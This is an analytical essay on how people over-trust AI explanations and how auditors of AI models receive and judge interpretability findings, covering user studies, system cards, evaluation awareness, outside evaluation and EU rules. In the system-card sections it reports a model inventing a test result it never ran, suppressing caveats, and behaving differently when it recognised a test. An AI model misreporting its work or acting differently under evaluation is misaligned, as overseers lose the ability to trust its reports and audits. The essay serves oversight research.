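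The researchers checked their own highlights by deleting all the words that weren't highlighted and running the most accurate system again. It gave its original answer for 98 percent of tweets with faithful highlights and 74 percent with random ones. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to judge without the score for random highlights.

### When people have nothing to check an explanation against

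The participants who distrusted the one-feature explanations knew enough about music to find loudness an implausible reason for liking a song. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which such knowledge could not help. The researchers showed 200 people abstract line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Every chart had similar bumps elsewhere, so only a highlight showed where to look. The researchers slid the highlight sideways so that it covered either all of the deciding stretch or only part of it. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

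| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

An explanation that was 70 percent correct was of little use, because guessing would have been right half the time. Participants mostly didn't notice, and 40 percent of those who saw these explanations said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those who saw perfect highlights. People's ratings of the explanations were somewhat related to how well they predicted, but only when the highlights were fully correct. The effect of a small error is less clear, because the gap between 100 and 85 percent could be anywhere from zero to 15 points.

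People who predicted well didn't always understand the rule either. With perfect highlights, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts correctly, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Likewise, an auditor who can predict a model's answers from diagrams of it may be wrong about how the model reaches those answers.

Overseers who look at features inside a network are more like the people with the line charts than the people with the songs. The Dallas diagram resembles both cases. A route through Texas looks right to an auditor who knows that Dallas is in Texas, but that knowledge is no evidence that the model takes that route, and it would make a false diagram just as convincing.

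Expertise does help when it concerns the same thing as the explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. An explanation of the whole model helped doctors suspect a spurious pattern, in which a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of expertise directly with 136 people who identified birds, first alone and then with an AI system's advice and an explanation that was sometimes wrong. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially the non-experts. Baer and colleagues also describe a later experiment on architectural styles, in which people who had received incorrect explanations did worse when they later worked without the AI. A false explanation may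 therefore also affect an auditor's next case, particularly if nobody corrects it.

Experts in birds or medicine know the subject of the AI's decision, but an auditor can't find fault with an attribution graph without knowing how such graphs go wrong, and years of experience in banking or medicine don't teach that.

### Following an explanation into a mistake

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* reported that explanations increased "blind trust" instead of helping people tell good advice from bad. Later experiments found the same tendency in other settings.

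In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose routes on a map. Participants chose first on their own, then again after an AI agent recommended a route that served the agent's interests, with an explanation that gave no real reason for it. The recommended route was typically longer, and the map showed the travel times throughout. At least once, 44 participants switched, and at the end 44 chose to have one of the agents installed in their car. The two most persuasive agents changed people's choices more than 43 percent of the time, and the others did so 15 and 18 percent of the time.

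The researchers then tried an agent that made an equally self-serving recommendation but only ranked the routes by speed, with no explanation. It changed people's choices 10.7 percent of the time. Some people evidently follow a recommendation regardless of what comes with it, and a poor explanation can raise that rate considerably. Worryingly, people could also see the evidence against the advice. An auditor who has the pruned graph may still rely on the one-page diagram, because using the graph means doing the comparison themselves.

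People who are unsure of the answer seem to be most at risk of false trust. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, participants said before each problem whether they knew the answer, might be able to work it out or couldn't solve it. Those who knew the answer didn't need an explanation, but for those who were unsure, a short summary of the model's reasoning did more harm than any other type of explanation tested. A one-page diagram is also a short summary of how a model got its answer, and overseers ask for one mainly when they can't judge the answer alone.

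*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that state how far an input could change before the system's decision would change. When participants could see all the relevant information about a case, explanations that gave a range of values made them rely on the system more. This effect disappeared when the researchers hid key information. People may be more cautious when they know they are missing something, so visible gaps could offer some protection against relying on the system too much. But relying on it less helps only when the system is wrong, and an explanation with pruned nodes doesn't show that anything was removed.

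### Telling users about the limits

If people don't spot the limits of an explanation themselves, a developer can state them. The most direct test of this is the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, in which warnings about unstable predictions had only small and inconsistent effects. On check questions scored from 1 to 5, the warned group averaged 3.99 and the others 3.40, so many of the warned participants had taken in the warning, but it barely changed how they judged individual cases. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the differences between groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for how trusting people had been at the start.

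It also made no difference whether the introductory examples showed the system at its most or least confident, and participants' judgements didn't become better matched to the system's performance over the 15 cases. Participants also had trouble separating their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and their ratings of the three had correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. The music listeners had similar trouble telling accuracy from completeness. A developer who surveys a board about its trust in "the explanation" and "the model" may get the same answer to both questions.

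People's trust in an AI system seems to depend more on their experience with it than on its statements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they had observed more strongly affected whether they accepted them. The same paper reports that hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

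An example with invented numbers shows why a general caveat can have this result. Suppose a developer gives an auditor two diagrams. One deserves a trust of 0.9 and the other 0.5, but the auditor gives both 0.9, so the errors are 0 and 0.4. A warning that "all diagrams are incomplete" lowers the auditor's trust in each by 0.2, to 0.7. Both errors are now 0.2, so the total is still 0.4. The auditor is more cautious but no better at telling the diagrams apart. A warning that identified the weak diagram and lowered trust in that one alone to 0.5 would remove the error.

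*Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes warning labels that state what an explanation should not be used for. A description of a model's training data might carry a label saying that it can't show whether an individual decision was fair. The labels are still only a proposal, and the skin-lesion results are a reason to test them before expecting much.

### Detail on request

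A developer could also offer both a simple picture and a full one through progressive disclosure, a design in which people see a short explanation first and open more detail when they want it. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) traces the idea to early office computers such as the Xerox Star and argues that it suits AI systems because people normally explain things to each other only when the situation calls for it. An overseer could start with the one-page diagram and open the pruned graph behind it only when needed.

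Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested explanations of AI systems' training data with 32 participants. The explanations covered details such as where the data came from and what it contained. They came in a summary version and a detailed one, each shown either all at once or in steps. Participants used them to assess the systems' strengths and weaknesses, then rated their trust, the systems' fairness, their own understanding and the mental effort involved.

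The detailed explanations increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding. They also took more effort, though the average was a moderate 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and participants still preferred them. Showing the detail in steps didn't reliably reduce the effort or change trust, but it made people feel they had learned more. The summaries sometimes left people doubtful, which may be the more appropriate reaction.

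These results weaken a common excuse for one-page diagrams, that readers can't cope with more, but they don't show that readers of the detailed version understood more. Anik and Bunt tried to measure understanding by grading participants' criticisms of the systems, but found that people could draw different and equally defensible conclusions from the same information. They also noticed that participants read some parts closely and passed over others, and they warn that detail can make people overestimate how much they understand. The line-chart experiment makes that warning more serious, because its participants felt they understood explanations that had taught them almost nothing. A pruned graph with hundreds of nodes is also much harder to read than a plain-language description of a dataset.

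Detail available on request helps only the people who request it. In the music study, participants consulted the sheet about the current song for nearly every recommendation, while those who had the flow chart of the whole process, one of the least-read sheets, looked at it about once. Yet people who referred to the flow chart were more likely to describe the process correctly than people who referred to any other sheet. An auditor might also overlook the next level of the loan diagram, because nothing in the diagram would prompt them to open it.

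Even if the auditor never opened the second level, its existence would give them less reason to think that anyone had hidden an omission, and they may blame their own haste instead. That is fair to an honest developer, but a dishonest one could use the second level to hide an awkward finding. The first page should therefore list the findings on later pages that could change the decision.

### Twenty minutes and a few pounds

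The studies are good at measuring first impressions and short-term reliance. They are much less like an audit in other respects:

| Study | Time per participant | Payment, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Under two hours | |
| Masters and colleagues | About 20 minutes | £5 |
| Ventura and colleagues | About 34 minutes | £7.20, plus £1.50 for the best tenth |
| Baer and colleagues | About 12 minutes | £3 |

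Auditors probably read explanations more carefully than online participants do, because an auditor may have to defend a report to people harmed by the model, while a participant who follows bad advice about a route on a screen loses nothing. None of these studies used attribution graphs, and their expert participants were experts in the subject of the task.

The largest gap in these user studies concerns how people discover an omission. An auditor might use a diagram for weeks and repeat its claims to colleagues before learning what it left out, and not necessarily from the developer. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that a common explanation method can name different features as important when someone runs it twice on the same case. An auditor who asked for a second explanation of the same case could therefore discover that the first was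 only one of several possible accounts.

*Incremental XAI* (2024) comes closer than the other studies to revealing an explanation's shortcomings to the people using it. Each time participants used the explanation during training, they saw the percentage difference between its estimate and the real system's output. But the researchers designed the experiment to measure understanding and memory, and it concerned trust only indirectly. Because participants saw the errors from the start, the study also couldn't show how they would react to discovering them later.

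The line-chart experiment would be easy to extend because Baer and colleagues generated the charts and so know exactly where each highlight was wrong. They could warn some participants at the start, show everyone the correct highlights at the end, and then offer a new set of explanations from the same source. They could then measure the loss of trust directly by recording whether people accepted the new set and how carefully they checked it. Repeating the experiment with working auditors, and waiting a month before showing the correct highlights, would cost more but would come much closer to the situation of someone who has already signed.

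## What auditors of AI models are given, and how its limits are stated

Auditors of leading AI models usually start from a system card, a long report that the developer publishes with a new model. Some also get private information and temporary access to the model. Anthropic's 2026 cards are useful here because they include findings about the models' internals.

### Readouts from inside Claude Mythos 5.1

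Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, has more than 200 pages, and about four of them concern the model's internals. Those pages rely on natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal states into written descriptions. An AI investigator built on Claude looked for differences between these descriptions and what the model had written. Claude then sorted the findings into ten patterns, which people reviewed.

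In one example, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code in that session. The descriptions indicated that the model "never actually ran it" and was making up the result. A reader can confirm from the set-up that the claim was false, but only the tool provides evidence for the more interesting finding that the model registered it was inventing something.

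Anthropic states that all the internal states came from an early snapshot of the model, and that the investigator worked on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Readers therefore know not to treat the examples as typical of the released model. But the card doesn't give the number of transcripts, the frequency of each pattern or the error rate of the descriptions. For example, a safety reviewer can't tell how often the model showed "suppressing a material caveat", a pattern in which it treats a caveat as important but leaves it out of its answer. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, and published two worked examples that readers can use to judge that conclusion.

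The same card gives more detail on the limits of Anthropic's behavioural audit, in which other AI models tested Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated sessions. It lists seven blind spots. For example, most sessions were in English, few were very long, and flaws in the simulated computers could show the model that it was being tested. An auditor whose client will use the model in Hindi can tell from this list that it needs more testing in that language. The card gives no such list for the internal readouts, perhaps because the tool is newer and its makers know less about how it fails.

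### What 43 percent leaves open

By November, Anthropic was publishing scores based on model internals as well as examples. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines one of these scores, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of the behavioural audit, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

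cheema complains that unclear wording and incomplete results make it hard to know how common evaluation awareness is. Part of the difficulty comes from the cut-off. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, and also awareness that had no visible effect on the model's actions. The other 57 percent of transcripts could therefore contain a lot of awareness or almost none.

The card also has little on whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, which matters more to an auditor. Suppose, with invented rates, that the model misbehaves in 1 percent of the sessions it treats as tests and 5 percent of the others. The audit would find misbehaviour in 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 5 = 3.3 percent of sessions, but the rate in real use could be close to 5 percent. If the model instead misbehaves equally often in both kinds of session, the 43 percent figure stays the same but the audit's result needs no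 correction.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, had already listed four limitations of its case that the risk from misaligned models was low. One was that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. An auditor can ask about a gap once it is named, and the November card also gave a number for this one. But to decide whether to rely on the audit, the auditor also needs to know how much the gap could change the result.

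### Who could check the findings

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. Outside testers also took part, including METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For its September assessment of how well the model could do AI research, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed an Anthropic employee. It could also use the model for ten business days and read its written reasoning.

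This was a reasonable basis for judging the model's research ability, which was METR's task. But METR could not have used it to check the readout from the browser game. That would have required the transcript, the early snapshot's internal states and the tool that described them, and METR lists none of these among its sources.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again worked from access to the model and some information from the company. It told readers that its observations dated from 23 September and directed them to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

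The November card also includes testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the list of its contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Auditors with closer access can also have closer commercial ties to the developer. *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, by the pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026), describes Anthropic paying the consultancy Accenture, already a customer and business partner, to evaluate its models with access close to an employee's. An auditor in that position could check far more than METR could in September, but might find it harder to publish an unwelcome result.

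### Corrections that readers may never see

Anthropic corrects its documents after publication and lists the changes at the front. One day after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, the company removed a quotation that had come from a different model. It also corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside reviewer, to match the latest version of that group's report.

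Anthropic made a more important correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model three days after publication. It clarified that the people who tried to defeat its monitoring system had attacked one key component, not the whole system. An overseer who read the first version could have trusted the monitoring more than the test justified. The list of changes is public and dated, but only people who return to the published document will see it.

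People can also object to something that a developer did disclose. Willison describes a "huge outcry" in June over a policy "tucked away" in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The policy covered how the models would handle requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible to users. According to its changelog, an earlier version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models described the original safeguards. The dispute concerned a policy, not an explanation of internals, but it suggests that disclosure does little to protect a developer from criticism if readers feel the information was hard to find.

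### What European rules require

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models also report to a regulator. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm BCLP, developers following its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report before releasing a model, explaining how they identified, analysed and reduced the most serious risks.

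The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluation. The wiki entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator.

The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument that the risks are acceptable would fail. This nearly requires developers to state an explanation's limits. If a developer argued that a model was safe because an attribution graph showed no deceptive features, the developer would have to consider what could undermine that argument. But if the graph were only an illustration, the requirement would not clearly apply to it. The Code has no separate rule for explanations of a network's internals.

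*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the AI Office could begin enforcing the Act's rules for new models in August 2026 and for older models a year later. The Act lets the Commission request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer that responds to a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. None of these powers specifically requires a developer to state an explanation's limits. Every attribution graph is incomplete, so a regulator can't apply the word "incomplete" literally to one and needs a way to decide which omissions matter.

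### How financial auditors decide what matters

Financial auditors face a similar problem, since they can't check every receipt. Under the international standard ISA 320, they set a threshold for material errors when they plan the audit. An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A second standard, ISA 450, covers what auditors do with the errors they find.

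Suppose a manufacturer reports a pre-tax profit of €40 million. Auditors commonly start with a threshold of 5% of profit, which here is €2 million. The auditor also sets a lower working threshold, say €1.5 million, to allow for undetected errors, and treats anything under €100,000 as trivial.

The auditor then finds that the company has left out €0.9 million of supplier bills and €0.6 million of warranty costs, and has overvalued its stock by €0.7 million. Each error is below the threshold, but together they overstate profit by €2.2 million, which is material. The auditor asks the company to correct all three. If the company corrects only the warranty costs, the remaining €1.6 million is below the main threshold but leaves little room for undetected errors. The auditor reports the uncorrected errors to the board and may have to do more work before signing.

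An error can also be material because of what it concerns. For example, an omission of €150,000 would be material if including the amount showed that the company had broken the terms of a loan.

The same approach works fairly well for the invented loan diagram. The model approved the application by a margin of 1.2, so any set of omitted influences that together add more than 1.2 in favour of approval is material. In the elimination test, the applicant's district and long covering letter each added less than that, but together they added more. The district might also be material by its nature, because an auditor checking for discrimination would want to know about it even if its effect were tiny.

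Setting a threshold in advance would also address one of Mowshowitz's complaints about the November card. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was somewhat better than earlier models at tasks relevant to biological weapons, but not by enough to cross the company's next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have crossed it. Without knowing this, an outsider can't tell whether the developer chose its standard after seeing the score.

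Auditing a neural network differs from auditing a company's finances because nobody has a complete explanation of how the network works. A financial auditor can compare the accounts with invoices, bank statements and the stock in the warehouse. When the books don't balance, a bookkeeper can put the difference in a temporary "suspense account" until someone traces it. Error nodes in an attribution graph similarly make the totals match without explaining the difference. But a bookkeeper can usually clear a suspense account by finding the missing transaction, while researchers often have no way to break an error node into features.

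Financial accounts also state everything in money, and auditors have decades of experience with thresholds such as 5 percent of profit. Nobody has comparable experience with attribution graphs, so a developer who treated omissions below 5 percent of the influence as immaterial would lack the evidence that supports the number in accounting. A threshold based on the decision, such as the margin of 1.2, is easier to defend, but it works only when the developer can measure each omission's effect.

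### How a caveat disappears between the engineer and the press

Even a well-chosen caveat has to survive several summaries. The Dallas diagram might reach the public through a series of statements like these, which are invented:

| Who writes it | What they write |
|---|---|
| Engineer | On this prompt, one route to "Austin" runs through Texas. There is also a direct route. |
| Auditor | The model finds the state before it finds the capital. |
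| Board secretary | The model works out its answers in steps. |
| Journalist | AI reasons step by step, audit finds. |

The auditor leaves out the direct route and the restriction to one prompt. The board secretary broadens the claim from capitals to answers in general, and the journalist extends it to AI in general. Each could defend their version as a fair summary of the previous one.

The auditor's sentence, "the model finds the state first", is a generic, a statement about a whole category that doesn't specify how many cases it covers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn that such statements can lead to overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences interpret them differently. An engineer may read the sentence as describing the prompt they tested, while a board member takes it to describe how the model always works.

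If each of the three later writers had a 70 percent chance of keeping a caveat, it would reach the public about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The real chance could be lower, because people who have to shorten a text often cut the qualifications first.

Language models now write many summaries, and they can make the problem worse. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) analysed almost 5,000 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from scientific journals. Most of the models often drew broader conclusions than the originals did. Versions of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and LLaMA did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

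News about the study lost some detail in the same way. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases. This omits the lower end of the range and replaces "broader" with "inaccurate", although a broader conclusion may be true.

Healthcare in Europe reports that chatbots were nearly five times more likely than people to generalise too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee use almost the same words, but they also give the odds ratio behind them, 4.85. The news report omits this figure, so its readers can't work out that the comparison is between odds, which measure how often something happens against how often it doesn't. If people overgeneralised in 10 percent of summaries, their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 0.54, or 35 percent of summaries,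 so the models would overgeneralise 3.5 times as often as people, not nearly five times.

Peters told Healthcare in Europe that, according to the findings, asking a model to be accurate made its summaries less reliable, though users may expect the opposite. An auditor therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "keep all the caveats".

PsyPost notes that the study was limited because it tested only a few types of prompt, concentrated on medical research and compared the models with summaries written by experts. The models are also old by late 2026, and although the newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones, that doesn't show how today's would perform. It is safest to compare any machine-written summary of a diagram with the developer's original caveats, which takes a few minutes if the caveats are all in one place.

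### A handover note for the Dallas graph

A developer could list those caveats in a short note attached to each graph. Nobody has tested whether the note proposed below would improve auditors' decisions or protect their trust. Its facts about the Dallas prompt come from Lindsey and colleagues' research, but the counts, percentages and arrangements are invented.

| Line | What the note would contain | Failure it should prevent |
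|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shows that one route to "Austin" runs through Texas. Cannot show that the model uses no shortcuts. | The auditor uses the graph to answer a question it can't settle. |
| Prompts covered | One. The team tried 12 similar prompts and could follow the mechanism in five. | The board takes one successful example as a general rule. |
| Share unexplained | 35 percent of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes or pruned nodes. The graph also doesn't explain attention. | The auditor assumes that a tidy drawing is nearly complete. |
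| Known distortions and omissions | The "Texas" box includes a feature for Texas law and government. The drawing leaves out a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". | The auditor discovers later that the developer knew about a gap and didn't mention it. |
| What would change the conclusion | The answer staying "Austin" after researchers replace the Texas features with California ones. In the test, it changed to "Sacramento". | Nobody can tell which new finding should reopen the decision. |
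| Who holds the full data | The developer's interpretability team keeps the unpruned graph and test results for five years. The auditor can inspect them on request. | An outside reviewer has to accept the drawing on trust. |
| How corrections will arrive | The developer emails every recipient within five working days, with the old and new drawings side by side. | A reader keeps using the first version because they never reopen the document. |

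The auditor should write the purpose line before the developer draws the graph. Otherwise, the developer could choose a purpose that the finished graph happens to serve.

Developers may like the second line least, because it shows how often the method failed. A success rate of five in 12 makes a clear diagram look less impressive, but it gives a board a better idea of how much of the model researchers can explain. The developer should count every prompt it tried, including any it abandoned early.

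The percentage in the third line could mislead in the same way as the loan diagram's 83 percent, so the developer should also state in the note where the gap is concentrated and whether it could change the conclusion, or admit to not knowing.

Confidentiality makes the sixth line difficult. A developer may have good reason not to let every auditor inspect a model's internal states, because those states could reveal trade secrets or help someone get around the model's safeguards. In that case, the note could name an independent evaluator with permission to inspect the data and confirm the other entries. The evaluator would need access to the internal states. Ordinary model use, which METR had for ten days in September, would not provide that access.

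A list of known problems can suggest that everything else has passed a test, so the developer should also describe in the fourth line how it looked for problems. For the Dallas graph, the developer might add, "We tested the arrows between Dallas, Texas and Austin but not the others."

Finally, people will copy the diagram into slides without the note. The developer can put the most important limit in the diagram's title, which is harder to crop out. If the title is "One of at least two routes from Dallas to Austin, on one prompt", a board member who sees only the slide will still know that there is at least one other route.
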